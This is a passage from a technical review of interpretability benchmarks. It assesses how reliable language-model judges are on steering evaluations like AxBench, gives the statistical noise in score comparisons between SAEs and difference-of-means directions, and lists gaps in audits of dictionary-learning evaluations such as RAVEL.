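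The judge is therefore about as good as one more human grader, but that is a low standard. Two people's grades have a correlation of 0.57, so one person's grades account for only about a third of the variation in another's. Averaging over hundreds of concepts removes most of the random disagreement, but not a bias that affects one method more than another, such as leniency towards text that repeats the concept's name. Thirty answers per person are too few to check each of the six methods for such a bias.

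*MetaSteer* (2026) reports somewhat better agreement, about 0.70, between GPT-4o-mini and one human grader on 50 steered outputs, half of them taken from Wu and colleagues. Its measure ignores constant offsets, so a judge that always scored half a point too high would still show perfect agreement. On a different steering benchmark, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between a language-model judge and humans over 432 answers. Agreement was highest, at 0.95, for the most specific concepts. Vague concepts may therefore partly explain the lower figure on AxBench, though the two benchmarks also give the judge different instructions.

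An average AxBench score near 0.165 over 500 concepts has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02, depending on how similar the five answers for a concept are. Difference-of-means directions lead SAEs by 0.074 overall across four layers, which is well outside this range. Their lead at the later layers is only 0.02 to 0.03, which could be sampling noise.

The concept list has not been audited in a comparable way. Jørgensen and Hansen come closest, in a study they present as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. Prompting and dictionaries both scored higher with their forum tags as concepts, so the choice of concepts affects both methods' scores. Nobody has measured whether it also changes how dictionaries trained on different objectives rank against each other.

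### Gaps in the audits

Both main audits rely largely on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin repeated the noise measurements on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, but left out RAVEL. The long training runs used one seed per dictionary. The comparison of nested variants used three, the minimum for separating the effect of the variant from the effect of the seed.

If real models store some concepts as something other than fixed directions, a test could track quality on SynthSAEBench but not on Gemma. Chanin did not audit SAEBench's absorption measure, which provides much of the evidence that nesting works as intended. Korznikov and colleagues did not train partly random transcoders, and neither audit includes end-to-end dictionaries.

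The largest gap in the evidence for RAVEL is the lack of ground truth about the model's features. Disentangle scores are repeatable, rise with training and fall when the directions are random, but none of this shows that a higher-scoring dictionary has found more of the model's real features. Testing that would require a language model that can answer questions about cities and whose internal features researchers already know.
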